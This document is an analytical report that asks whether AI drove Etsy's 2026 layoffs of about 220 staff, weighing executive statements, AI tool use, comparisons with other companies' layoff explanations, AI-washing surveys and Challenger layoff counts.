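The Next Web reported that Etsy's shares closed 0.7% lower on 5 August and fell another 1.6% in after-hours trading. Only the after-hours fall could be a response to the announcement, because Etsy had scheduled its results for after the close. Investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once, including the results, a higher sales forecast, the buyback and the layoffs, so that small fall can't be attributed to any one of them.

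Investors reacted more strongly to the third-quarter results. On the morning of 28 October the shares rose by as much as 6.5%, then fell back to $91.22, up 4.2% and their highest price in a year. StockStory attributed the rise to faster sales growth, wider margins and higher advertising income. The shares had gained 59.3% since the start of 2026, but they are volatile, with 25 moves of more than 5% in the previous 12 months. By midday on 16 November they were down to $86.21, according to Earnings Feed's *ETSY INC* (2026).

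The October rise shows that investors liked how the business was performing, but not why Etsy cut the jobs. They would have welcomed higher profits whether saving money was Etsy's aim or a result of reorganising.

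## Did AI play a part in the cuts?

Etsy has disclosed much more evidence on some of the four senses of "AI-driven" than on others. Its executives have told investors a good deal about AI in the company's products, which helps to test whether reallocation or market pressure led to the cuts. Much of the evidence on replacement and anticipation comes from one executive's remarks at a conference.

### AI coding tools at Etsy

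That executive is Rafe Colburn, who runs product and engineering, the department that lost most of the jobs. He spoke on a panel that DX published as *AI and engineering productivity*. The panel probably took place in the first half of 2026, before the cuts, because he mentioned returning to Etsy "last year" and interns due to arrive "this summer".

The moderator asked whether putting AI at the centre of software development would mean fewer engineers. Colburn said that a job is a bundle of tasks and that AI is a "clean substitute" for some of them. But he expected software to become cheaper to build and demand for it to keep rising, so he did not think companies would need fewer engineers in the near future. "I bet against it," he said. He gave much the same answer about junior engineers.

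He also said that Etsy's engineers were using the tools and producing more code than before, and he thought automated code reviews were helping to keep up its quality. He considered the spread of AI inevitable, so he hadn't ordered anyone to use it. He said a programmer who refused to use an AI coding tool would sound like one who refused to use a text editor, and would struggle to get past a first job interview. Colburn had also discussed his engineers' use of AI publicly in January 2026, on a podcast that Rich Ziade co-hosts.

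Colburn's bet is decent evidence against replacement because he made it before anyone was asking him to explain layoffs. But his audience worked in software, and an executive who wants to keep good engineers has a reason to tell them their jobs are safe. Still, he also told them things they might not like, such as the remark about job interviews, which makes it less likely that he was only being reassuring.

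An increase in code also doesn't show whether AI played a part in the cuts. An engineer who writes twice as much code with an AI tool may be finishing twice as many useful projects, or writing longer programs that do the same things. Colburn gave no figures for how many engineers used the tools, how much of the code AI wrote or how much faster projects were moving. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the tools saved the work of five engineers or 200.

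In its annual results, Etsy (2026) reported product development costs of $450.2 million for 2025, up 1.6% from 2024. It spent another $39.3 million on building its websites and apps, up by about a third, and recorded that money as investment. These costs are a rough check on AI's role, because they might have started to fall if AI had taken over a large part of the department's work by the end of 2025.

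The check is weak. The totals include Depop, which was growing fast, and Reverb for part of the year, so they could hide a fall at the main marketplace. AI tools also cost money, and they could have improved enough in the first half of 2026 to change how many engineers Etsy needed.

### Could Etsy have expected to need fewer people?

Colburn's argument that cheaper software creates more demand is about the software industry as a whole, and it may not hold for every company in it. If AI lets each engineer do 25% more work, 800 engineers can do what used to take 1,000. A company with plenty of worthwhile projects will keep all 1,000 and build more, but one that has few such projects, or whose managers can't supervise that many projects at once, may keep 800. Etsy had just gone from three marketplaces to one, so it could have been either kind of company.

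To get the same amount done with 12% fewer people, Etsy would have needed each remaining employee to do about 14% more, which is not a large gain. The figure would be higher in product and engineering. If the department had 600 people and lost 150, for example, the other 450 would each have to do a third more.

AI may also have made those handoffs a bigger problem. Colburn said that waiting for a colleague to review code is tolerable when the code took two days to write, but not when it took 10 minutes. His example implies that as coding gets faster, delays in review become more worth fixing.

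Suppose a change to the site takes two days to program and then waits three days for reviews and approvals. A reorganisation that halves the wait shortens the project from five days to three and a half, a saving of 30%. If an AI tool cuts the programming to 10 minutes, the project takes just over three days, and the same reorganisation saves nearly 50%. AI has made the reorganisation more valuable without replacing anyone.

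Colburn saw a version of this problem at Etsy. He said the company had a 20-year-old code base and many processes, some of them unwritten. People who didn't "jump through the hoops" couldn't get anything done, and he thought such obstacles led people to use AI less and benefit less from it. A few months later, Etsy restructured his department to reduce handoffs and remove levels of management.

This is the most plausible way AI could have influenced the new structure, and it fits the chief executive's remark that the tools were changing "the ways we work together". But it is an inference from what Colburn said, and he didn't suggest laying anyone off. Large companies complained about silos and slow approvals long before AI could write code. A wish to get more out of AI, like the official explanation, explains the merged teams better than the number of jobs cut.

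### How machine learning supports the marketplace

Etsy's case for machine learning starts with search. Sellers describe unusual goods in their own words, and a search engine that only matches words makes obvious mistakes. In FashionUnited's *Even handicraft marketplace Etsy needs AI to compete, says CEO*, Silverman, who was chief executive in 2024, said that a classic search engine couldn't distinguish a wedding dress from a wedding dress hanger, but AI could.

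By the summer of 2026, Etsy had also built profiles of more than 65 million buyers. That equals about three-quarters of its 87 million active buyers, although some profiles may belong to people who no longer shop there. CX Dive (2026) reported that each profile held three times as many signals about the buyer as it had earlier in the year. A signal might be a search, a purchase or a listing the person looked at and left.

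Etsy uses the profiles to choose what each person sees in search results, the app's home feed and marketing messages, according to PYMNTS's *Etsy Uses AI to Fix Its Discovery Problem*. Two people who search for "blue vase" can get different results. Each visit adds to the profile and should improve the results of the next. Etsy also changed the home feed to show fewer recently viewed items and more new ones. Sales through the app grew 12.5% in the second quarter, compared with 7.5% for the whole marketplace, though the app's faster growth could have had other causes, including marketing.

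Machine learning has its clearest effect on revenue in advertising. Sellers pay to have their listings shown more prominently, and software selects which ads to show each shopper. It also paces each seller's budget so the money doesn't run out before the best customers arrive. PYMNTS reported that, apart from the effect of selling Reverb, the rise in Etsy's take rate over the year to June came from advertising, helped by improvements to this software.

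Advertising accounted for about half a percentage point of the rise in take rate. The Etsy marketplace sold about $10.5 billion of goods in 2025, so half a point would bring in about $52 million a year. The layoffs would save a similar amount, an estimated $44 million to $66 million. Machine learning wasn't the only possible reason for the rise in advertising revenue, but a chief executive looking at these numbers would have good reason to want more people who could improve the advertising software.

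Etsy's engineers described another project on the company's blog, *Code as Craft*, in May 2026. The details that make a handmade item distinctive are often buried in a long description, next to the returns policy, or visible only in a photograph. The engineers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available language model that can also process images, to write a short summary of each listing for Etsy's search and recommendation systems.

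They trained it on records of what buyers did. Each example contained a search query and two listings, one that a buyer had clicked on, bought or saved as a favourite and one that the buyer hadn't. The model summarised both listings, and an existing search model scored how closely each summary matched the query. The reward was the chosen listing's score minus the other's. If the mug a buyer chose scored 0.8 and the other mug scored 0.5, the reward would be 0.3. A vague summary stuffed with popular words would tend to raise both scores, so the reward would be small. The model got larger rewards by finding details that set one mug apart from the other.

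The engineers then gave the summaries to a different model, which judges whether a listing is relevant to a search. The model scored 8.7% higher on a standard measure of accuracy with the summaries than with keywords from the sellers' descriptions. Etsy hadn't yet tried the summaries on live shoppers, but was planning to.

None of this looks like AI replacing staff. Etsy had more than 130 million listings, and summarising them by hand at a minute each would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 1,000 people. Etsy could never have paid staff to do that. Machine learning has also extended the work of staff who choose items by hand. In PYMNTS's *Etsy Focuses on App Users as Revenues Tick Up*, the chief product officer at the time explained that staff would pick roughly 50 listings that illustrated a trend and software would expand the collection to about 1,000.

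### Did Etsy exchange some skills for others?

The evidence for reallocation comes from what Etsy's two most senior executives said just after announcing the cuts. The finance chief, Lanny Baker, singled out "expanding and strengthening our team's machine learning skills" as an aim, The Next Web reported. Patel Goyal went further on the analyst call. According to CX Dive, she presented the changes as being about deeper machine-learning expertise and "really strong cross-functional teams", and spoke of concentrating Etsy's talent where it could have the greatest effect.

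Patel Goyal's remark matters more than Baker's because she named machine-learning expertise as part of the restructuring's purpose. Hiring machine-learning specialists would not by itself connect AI to the layoffs, since most large online retailers want them. She had a motive to mention the expertise, because investors like to hear about AI and it makes a layoff sound like progress. Even so, it was odd to volunteer this a day after telling staff that AI hadn't driven the decisions, unless she meant something narrower by "AI" or "driven".

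Training a language model on buyers' behaviour takes knowledge of statistics and of how such models learn, which a designer or a programmer who builds checkout pages may not have, though some could learn it. Colburn told the DX panel that leaders who didn't give people time to learn, including experienced engineers adapting to AI, were "doing it wrong". If Etsy followed his advice, it could have retrained some of its staff instead of replacing them.

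Etsy also had enough cash to hire the specialists without dismissing anyone. Such a company may still want to limit a department's size, because every additional team needs managers and has to coordinate with the others. That would be a reason to replace some employees with specialists, but a less pressing one than a shortage of money.

Reallocation also can't easily account for all 220 jobs. Etsy expected to have about 1,600 employees after the cuts, so it wasn't planning to refill every position by the end of September. If it later hired 60 machine-learning specialists, for example, it would have replaced at most 60 of the jobs and eliminated at least 160.

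Hiring since August is the best test of whether Etsy followed through, but counting job advertisements could mislead. Before the layoffs, Etsy had machine-learning teams for search and inventory, which would have needed new people from time to time anyway. Stronger evidence would be a rise in the share of engineering vacancies that ask for these skills, compared with the months before August, or the appointment of a senior machine-learning executive with a larger team than before. Departures matter too, because a company that loses as many specialists as it hires has not deepened its expertise. Retraining would not appear in job advertisements.

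The third-quarter results also contained little information about hiring. Patel Goyal was still interested in AI after Etsy announced the layoffs. On the October call, she told analysts that AI would "fundamentally change how people discover and shop" and that Etsy was "leaning into that change", James reported.

### Are AI assistants changing how people shop on Etsy?

Etsy began selling through AI assistants about a year before that call. In autumn 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to let people buy Etsy items inside ChatGPT. In January 2026 it made agreements with Google and Microsoft to let signed-in users in the United States buy some Etsy items in Google's AI search mode and Gemini app, and in Microsoft's Copilot. Etsy also arranged for the payments company Stripe to handle purchases from several assistants through one connection, which should reduce the engineering work needed to add each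 new partner.

In May, Etsy launched a test version of its app inside ChatGPT, where shoppers can describe what they want in ordinary language and compare items. On its own site, Etsy was testing a gift assistant that lets buyers describe the person or occasion instead of guessing search terms.

AI assistants could threaten Etsy even if they send it customers. Shoppers on Etsy's own site see ads that sellers pay for, and these ads drove most of Etsy's revenue growth at the end of 2025. Shoppers who buy an item an assistant suggests would see fewer ads, so Etsy might make the same number of sales but earn less from each. An assistant might also suggest buying somewhere other than Etsy.

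AI agents have had a small effect on Etsy's sales so far. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that assistants and other AI agents accounted for less than 1% of Etsy's traffic at the end of June. These visitors were more likely to buy than others and spent more per order. If a visit from an agent led to twice as much spending as an average visit, 1% of traffic would produce about 2% of sales, or roughly $52 million of the $2.6 billion sold in the quarter. The previous autumn, Patel Goyal had called such visits "a small slice of e-commerce traffic," and Retail Dive had reported that their share was growing.

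Etsy might be losing business that its traffic figures don't show, because a person who asks a chatbot for a handmade lamp and buys one elsewhere never visits Etsy. But if many people were doing that, the marketplace's sales would probably have suffered, and their growth was speeding up.

Etsy was under market pressure when it laid off staff in December 2023. Wayt and Gehan's *Etsy Cuts 11% of Headcount as Competition From Shein and Temu Mounts* described a company struggling with weaker consumer spending and cheap rivals. AI assistants had not put Etsy under anything like that pressure by August 2026.

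Patel Goyal also seemed to regard AI more as an opportunity than a danger. She told analysts that "the biggest opportunity for AI" was "on Etsy itself", in connecting buyers with the right sellers. In October she argued that human creativity would matter more as AI made products easier to copy. Her optimism isn't strong evidence, because chief executives rarely tell investors that a new technology threatens their company. Etsy's actions are more informative. Within about eight months of first agreeing to sell through ChatGPT, it had made similar agreements with Google and Microsoft and built its own ChatGPT app. Etsy would not have moved so fast if it had expected little from AI shopping.

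So Etsy may have reorganised partly to prepare for a change in shopping that had barely started. That would be hard to distinguish from reallocation, because the preparation would mostly involve hiring people who know how to use machine learning to match buyers with goods.

### A verdict on each sense

More than one of the four senses can apply, and Etsy may have cut different jobs for different reasons. It could have dismissed a manager because it merged two teams, and a web programmer because it wanted a machine-learning specialist instead. For each sense, the verdict below is therefore about whether AI contributed to a meaningful share of the 220 cuts.

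| Sense | Verdict | Evidence that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Undetermined, but unlikely on the public evidence | A breakdown of the cuts by role, or named employees describing AI tools that had taken over their work |
| Anticipation | Undetermined | Budgets or plans from before August that show how much work Etsy expected from each engineer |
| Reallocation | Supported as an aim, but on an unknown scale | Hiring records showing that few machine-learning specialists joined, or that Etsy would have hired them anyway |
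| Market pressure | Contradicted as a response to lost sales, undetermined as preparation for the future | Board papers that give AI shopping as a reason for the restructuring |

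## Why do companies claim or deny that AI caused layoffs?

Patel Goyal's denial is stronger evidence if she would have explained the cuts differently had AI driven them. Outsiders can't know whether she would have, but they can look at how other chief executives explained their layoffs in 2025 and 2026, and what each stood to gain. The explanations varied a good deal, even among companies that made cuts within two weeks of Etsy's.

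### How other employers explained their cuts

The table compares Etsy with five other companies. Salesforce sells business software, Block runs the payment services Cash App and Square, Patreon lets fans pay artists and writers directly, and Zillow lists homes for sale and rent.

| Employer | Jobs cut | In the employer's words | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, September 2025 | 4,000 in customer service | "I need less heads" | Credited AI |
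| Amazon, October 2025 | 14,000 | "It's culture" | Denied it, "right now at least" |
| Block, February 2026 | Nearly half of staff | "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" | Credited AI |
| Patreon, July 2026 | 93 (20%) | "we are not making the above changes because we believe AI replaces humans" | Denied replacement, admitted an influence |
| Zillow, August 2026 | More than 500 (about 7%) | "a disciplined cost structure" | Would not say |
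| Etsy, August 2026 | About 220 (12%) | "weren't driven by AI" | Denied it, but said AI was changing the work |

Salesforce's Marc Benioff tied his cuts specifically to customer service, according to a Fortune headline. Jack Dorsey's explanation at Block was much broader. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Block's profit was growing and that it was returning more cash to shareholders through buybacks. Dorsey, like Patel Goyal, was therefore cutting staff at a healthy company, but unlike her, he attributed the cuts to AI.

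Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, came closest to Patel Goyal's wording, because he denied both motives. He told analysts that the decision was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven", according to *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). But that June, Jassy had told all employees that AI would reduce the number of people Amazon needed for some existing jobs, according to *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments* (Smolyn). *It's culture, not costs or AI* (Singh, 2025) notes that an Amazon blog post had also linked the October cuts to the rise of AI.

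Jassy's statements are consistent if he meant that AI hadn't yet replaced anyone but that Amazon expected it to, and his phrase "not right now at least" allows that reading. Before Etsy's layoffs, by contrast, Rafe Colburn, who ran the department that lost most of the jobs, had publicly bet against needing fewer engineers. This makes Patel Goyal's denial somewhat easier to believe than Jassy's.

Patreon made a similar announcement 13 days before Etsy's. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, called the business "healthy and strong" and said he was "flattening the organization" to help it adapt faster, according to 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce*. He praised his colleagues' creativity and judgement, which he said AI couldn't replace, and offered at least 16 weeks' pay. But he also said AI had changed how Patreon works and builds products, and that this "does have an impact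 on how we operate and organize".

Conte's last admission goes further than anything in Etsy's memo. In his email announcing Patreon's new organisation, he connected AI to the way the company was organised, while Patel Goyal left her readers to make that connection. He was also more open about money, giving lower costs as one of the aims, according to The American Bazaar's *Patreon CEO announces 20% layoffs due to rapid market changes* (2026). Engadget's *Patreon is laying off 20 percent of its staff* reported that he had said earlier in the year that Patreon would be "dead in three years" unless it embraced AI.

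Zillow announced its cuts the day before Etsy did, and its chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, talked about efficiency and costs. Some coverage treated the layoffs as part of an AI strategy because Wacksman had called Zillow "AI-native". He used that phrase on an earnings call in May, not to explain the August layoffs (Real Estate News, 2026). The Next Web's *Zillow calls itself "AI-native"* reports that two news outlets asked Zillow whether AI had played a part and got no answer.

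Other chief executives had attributed layoffs to AI, admitted it had some influence or refused to discuss it. Patel Goyal instead flatly denied that AI drove Etsy's layoffs, then qualified the denial a few lines later.

### Why a company might credit AI

AI washing means blaming or crediting AI for a decision that had other causes. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes how an employer that presents layoffs as part of an AI strategy appears to be planning ahead, which investors tend to like.

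Companies may attribute layoffs to AI because the other explanations are often embarrassing. Suppose a company hired 1,000 people during a boom and demand then flattened. The company now wants to dismiss 500 of them. If the chief executive gives that explanation, investors learn that sales are weak and that management hired too many people. If she says that AI now lets a smaller team do the work, the dismissals look like progress. Few outsiders could check her claim, because it depends on how much work the remaining staff can do.

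Companies that have already spent heavily on AI have a further motive. Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, argued in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that their managers are under pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to do it. He and his colleagues found that announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together. Some companies had cut jobs first to free money for AI, which is reallocation rather than AI washing.

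Chief executives may also link layoffs to AI to motivate the remaining staff to adopt it, a reason given in the headline of Brady's *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* (2026). Employees who believe that colleagues lost their jobs to AI have a reason to learn to use it.

What companies say about AI and layoffs also depends on what is in fashion. In 2024, according to Axios, the payments company Klarna boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. By November 2025, Colvin (2025) thought that big companies increasingly regarded such talk as acceptable and "even virtuous". Chief executives had grown more careful by August 2026, so the timing may partly explain Etsy's wording.

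### How common is AI washing?

The most widely quoted evidence is a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a careers website. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints.

Other answers from the same survey suggest that companies overstated AI's role. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) reported that 9% of the managers said AI had fully replaced some roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% said it had little or no effect on staffing. Only 17% named AI or automation as the main reason for layoffs in 2026, and the same share named reorganisation.

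If the 59% who emphasised AI and the 45% who saw little or no effect from it are both shares of all 1,000 managers, the two groups must overlap, because they add up to 104%. Between 4% and 45% of the managers therefore emphasised AI despite seeing little or no effect from it. Only these managers clearly admitted to AI washing, since a manager whose company really had hired fewer people because of AI could emphasise it without misleading anyone.

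The survey has other weaknesses as a guide to Etsy. It polled hiring managers, who seldom write chief executives' announcements to investors. The 59% figure also combines layoffs with hiring freezes, and AI may have contributed more to the freezes.

Ma cited a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives believed that AI hadn't yet raised productivity at their companies. Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reported that more than 90% also saw no effect on employment. An executive answering a researcher has less reason to impress anyone than one announcing layoffs, so the contrast with public claims about AI is suspicious. But an average across many kinds of company is weak evidence about the minority that use AI heavily. If 8% of companies had cut jobs because of AI, they could account for many headlines without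 contradicting the survey.

AI washing is also easy to confuse with cutting jobs or slowing hiring in anticipation of what AI will do. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* describes a 2025 survey in which 75% of business leaders agreed that AI was not a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. Those leaders may have been sincerely uncertain. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester also found that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and that it expects employers to quietly reverse half of those cuts. Employers that cut jobs because they expected too much from AI were still honest when they gave AI as the reason.

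*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman is well placed to know, but his company sells AI, so he has an interest in AI not being blamed for lost jobs.

A more practical test is whether an employer that cites AI names the work it changes. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, and the labour-data company Lightcast argue that employers should do this, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Benioff named customer service, so his explanation passes at least partly. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, laid off 1,100 people, and his explanation also passes at least partly. He said AI was coming for "measurers", and Semafor's *We need a new AI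 vocabulary* listed accountants, lawyers, marketers and middle managers among those he cut deeply. Dorsey's sentence about "intelligence tools" is too general to pass by itself.

Etsy did not attribute its August 2026 layoffs to AI, so they were not a case of AI washing, in which a company exaggerates AI's role. Its critics suspect that AI did matter and that Etsy played it down. Surveys about exaggerated claims can't be used to estimate how often companies understate AI's role.

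### Do investors reward companies that credit AI?

Researchers usually measure an announcement's effect on a company's share price with an event study. They estimate how much the shares would have moved that day given the market's movement, and subtract that from the actual movement. For example, if the shares normally move in line with the market but rise 3% on a day the market rises 1%, researchers attribute the other 2 percentage points to the announcement. Averaging over many announcements reduces the influence of unrelated news about any one company.

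Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed US companies over five years. The average share-price return around the AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of them drew a reaction that was negative or close to zero. Block's shares were an exception and jumped.

An average reaction near zero could still mean that mentioning AI helps, if investors usually mark down companies that announce layoffs for other reasons. A fair test would compare similar layoffs at similar times, some attributed to AI and some not. That is difficult because companies choose their explanations partly based on how they expect investors to respond.

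The television network CNBC made a simpler count, which Briefs summarised in *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Of 23 large companies that had tied layoffs to AI, 13 were trading lower on 15 May 2026 than on the day they announced the cuts. This is weak evidence that investors punish companies for citing AI, because if each company's shares had an even chance of falling, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time.

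The count also covers periods of several months, when other events could have affected share prices. Salesforce's shares were down about 32%, but early in 2026 investors had been selling software stocks in general, for fear that AI-powered rivals would replace the companies. Even so, the academic paper *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that shares fell at 56% of companies in the months after they announced job cuts, and contrasts it with earlier reports that layoffs raised share prices.

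By late 2025, Goldman Sachs had found that investors were punishing companies for layoffs attributed to AI, according to a column quoted in the online discussion *A survey of 1,000 hiring managers*. But Amazon's shares rose 1.2% as news of its layoffs broke, three days before its chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied that AI was behind them.

A chief executive who attributed layoffs to AI in August 2026 could therefore hope for a reaction like Block's but had little reason to count on one. By denying that AI drove the cuts, Patel Goyal probably gave up only a chance of pleasing some investors. But her incentive depended on what she expected, and Ma thinks managers generally expect AI investment and job cuts to raise their company's value.

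### Why a company might deny it

The most immediate reason to deny that AI caused layoffs is how the remaining staff might react. Ma's team analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews overall. Companies whose employees felt better about AI also tended to be more productive. Ma believes that fear of losing their jobs makes people less willing to use AI well. If so, blaming layoffs on AI would undermine a company's investment in it. The evidence for that effect is a correlation, and employees at a struggling company might be gloomy about AI because they are gloomy about everything. But a chief executive could reasonably act on it, particularly at Etsy, where Colburn had let engineers adopt AI tools voluntarily.

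A denial may not reassure workers. In a survey reported by CPA Practice Advisor (*53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, 2026), 53% of laid-off workers believed that AI had played a role in their job loss. The share who only suspected it was nine percentage points larger than the share whose employers had confirmed it, which implies about 31% and 22%. Suspicion was most common among young workers. People Matters reported that 39% of Generation Z workers whose employers hadn't told them AI was involved suspected it anyway, compared with 25% of Generation X workers in the same position.

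These workers can't see why their employers picked them for layoffs, so the survey measures distrust better than it measures AI's effects. But it does suggest that many people will blame AI if an employer doesn't mention it. That gives companies a reason to deny that AI played a role, whether or not it did.

The wider public is also wary of AI. An AP-NORC poll (October 2026), "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", found that 64% of US adults held that view. The question was about AI in general, and people who dislike its pace may still buy from a shop that uses it. Still, a consumer company gains little goodwill by announcing that AI has taken its employees' jobs.

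Even companies that build AI have softened their language. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A year later, in May 2026, he said companies could use AI to accomplish more instead of laying people off. Tech Brew found the timing of such shifts convenient because public opinion was souring.

Semafor noted that several technology chief executives were nervous about a public backlash strong enough to drive a movement to ban AI. Politicians follow public opinion, and an employer that attributes its layoffs to AI gives lawmakers an example to cite. This was probably a minor consideration for Etsy, because 220 job cuts at an online craft marketplace would attract much less attention in Washington than 14,000 at Amazon.

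### What Etsy sells, and its rules on AI-made listings

Unlike most technology companies, Etsy had a commercial reason to deny that AI caused its layoffs: people come to Etsy for things that other people have made. EcomCrew's *Etsy Calls Itself "Human-Centered"* pointed out that, in the shareholder letter describing the layoffs, Patel Goyal called being a "human-centered marketplace" Etsy's greatest strength. Telling shoppers in the same week that software had replaced 220 of its own employees would have damaged that message.

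Wahba (2026) reports in *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* that sellers had already complained that listings made with AI often appeared above their original work in search results and undercut them on price. Many sellers have left. Wahba also blamed AI-generated art, along with resold and mass-produced goods, for eroding buyers' trust. Active buyers fell from a peak of about 93 million in 2023 to 86.5 million at the end of 2025, although competition and weak consumer spending also hurt Etsy in those years.

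Etsy tightened its rules in October 2026. Most listings now need at least one unedited photograph of the product against a real background, and sellers have to disclose more about their use of AI, even where Etsy allows it. The photograph requirement makes it harder to advertise an object that exists only as a generated image. It does less about a real mug printed with a generated picture, because the seller can photograph the mug, so buyers depend on the seller to disclose that the picture was generated.

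Etsy wants AI to help find listings that break the rules, and it says AI helps sellers write descriptions and manage stock. Patel Goyal argues that people should make the goods and AI should help buyers find them. Her August denial that AI drove the layoffs fits that position well, but this doesn't show whether the denial was true.

Patreon shows the same pattern. Like Etsy, it sells access to human creativity, and a week before its layoffs it announced a partnership with Cloudflare to stop AI companies from copying creators' posts. Of the companies in the table, Etsy and Patreon had the most to lose from looking hostile to human work. Patel Goyal denied that AI drove her cuts, and Conte denied that he was making his because AI replaces humans. Block and Salesforce, which sell payment services and business software, risked less by saying the opposite. Six companies are far too few to prove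 a rule, but the explanations fit the companies' brands, which is a reason to treat them partly as marketing.

### How commentators received the denial

Much of the coverage reported Patel Goyal's words without judging them. In Inside Retail, the headline of McLymore's *Etsy culls workforce* continued "but AI is not to blame", which presented Patel Goyal's claim as fact, although the photograph's caption attributed it to her. Retail Dive wrote more drily that under Patel Goyal Etsy "is embracing dichotomies". Steiner drew attention to the money Etsy had just received for Depop. EcomCrew focused more on whether Etsy's treatment of its sellers matched its human-centred brand.

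The Next Web was the harshest critic. It dismissed the talk of speed and focus as a standard cover story and called the cuts a "growth layoff", made by a profitable company whose business was improving. It also noted that the cuts fell hardest on the teams that Etsy said it wanted to strengthen with machine-learning skills. This is its strongest point because it rests on what Etsy's finance chief said about the company.

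The comparison with other companies is less reliable. The Next Web wrote that Zillow had presented its cuts as a bet on becoming faster and more AI-native rather than as a way to reduce costs, but in its own report on Zillow it had quoted Wacksman on cost discipline and said the company wouldn't discuss AI. Zillow's shares had fallen more than 47% that year, so it had reason to promise investors lower costs. If profitable companies were explaining their cuts in such different ways, Etsy wasn't just repeating a standard explanation, even though Patreon used much of the same wording.

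The charge of "cover" also needs more evidence than a motive. Patel Goyal had good reasons to deny that AI drove the layoffs, but she would have had the same reasons if the denial was true. Her motive means only that readers shouldn't rely on her word alone.

Etsy's denial is evidence only to the extent that the company was more likely to issue it if it was true than if it was false. As a rough illustration, suppose Etsy would have issued it 90% of the time if AI hadn't driven the cuts, and 60% of the time if AI had, otherwise crediting AI or, like Zillow, keeping quiet. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance that AI didn't drive the cuts at 60%, which is 90 / (90 + 60). If the brand was so important that Etsy would have issued the denial 85% of the time even when AI was responsible, that chance falls to about 51%.

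The legal risk of a false statement and the chance of a reaction like Block's both raise the estimate a little, because they would have made a false denial less attractive. The word "driven" lowers it, because the word is loose enough that Patel Goyal could have used it honestly even if AI had contributed.

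## How are such layoffs counted?

Etsy's 220 job cuts could appear in three US counts: a private firm's monthly tally of announced layoffs, the notices that employers must send to the authorities before large layoffs, and the government's labour statistics. The tally and the notices can record AI as a cause, but both depend heavily on what the employer says, so Patel Goyal's statements affect the data that someone might use to check them.

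### The Challenger report

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month. CME Group (2026) describes Challenger's report as a count of corporate announcements based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger also follows the news closely enough to have recorded the loss of 12 nursing jobs at a Bronx hospital system, so it is unlikely to have missed a cut of 220 jobs at a listed company.

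The count lists each job cut under one reason. In the August 2026 figures, the numbers for the various reasons add up exactly to the month's total. If a company merges its teams, wants higher profits and also needs money for AI, each job it cuts is still listed under only one of those reasons.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) shows how the firm decides whether to count job cuts under AI. Visa attributed a 7% reduction to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and the firm counted those cuts under AI. Cuts at Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, were harder to classify. Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting new software, and the nurses' union said AI was replacing people. Hospital leaders called that misleading and didn't make clear which product they were using. The firm put the jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)",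 a category for cases where an employer names new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

Etsy's statements fit neither category. Patel Goyal's remark to analysts about machine-learning expertise came closest to what Visa said, but it would hardly outweigh her explicit denial that AI drove the layoffs. Etsy said in its filing that the plan aimed to simplify its structure, so "Restructuring" is the natural label.

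The July report came out on 6 August, the morning after Etsy's announcement. Employers attributed 10,970 cuts to AI, the leading reason for the fifth month in a row, and 2,815 to restructuring. Etsy's explanation looked unusual next to these national figures.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists restructuring as the leading reason for job cuts in the month of Etsy's layoffs, with 16,173 cuts. AI fell to fourth, with 3,462.

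| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| November | 75,321 | about 21,000 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

These swings are too large to reflect monthly changes in what AI can do. A few big employers can change the ranking, and nearly all of the 4,113 telecommunications cuts in August came from a single restructuring announcement.

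The August report doesn't name Etsy, but its table of reasons for job cuts limits where the 220 jobs could appear. "No Reason Provided" has 75 cuts and "Consolidation" has 198, so neither could include all of them. "Possibly AI" has none. Most of the categories that are large enough, such as bankruptcy or a cattle shortage, don't apply. If the firm counted the whole cut in August, it almost certainly listed the jobs under restructuring, or perhaps cost-cutting, which had 1,171 cuts. Counting them under AI instead would have raised the AI total by about 6% and left AI in fourth place.

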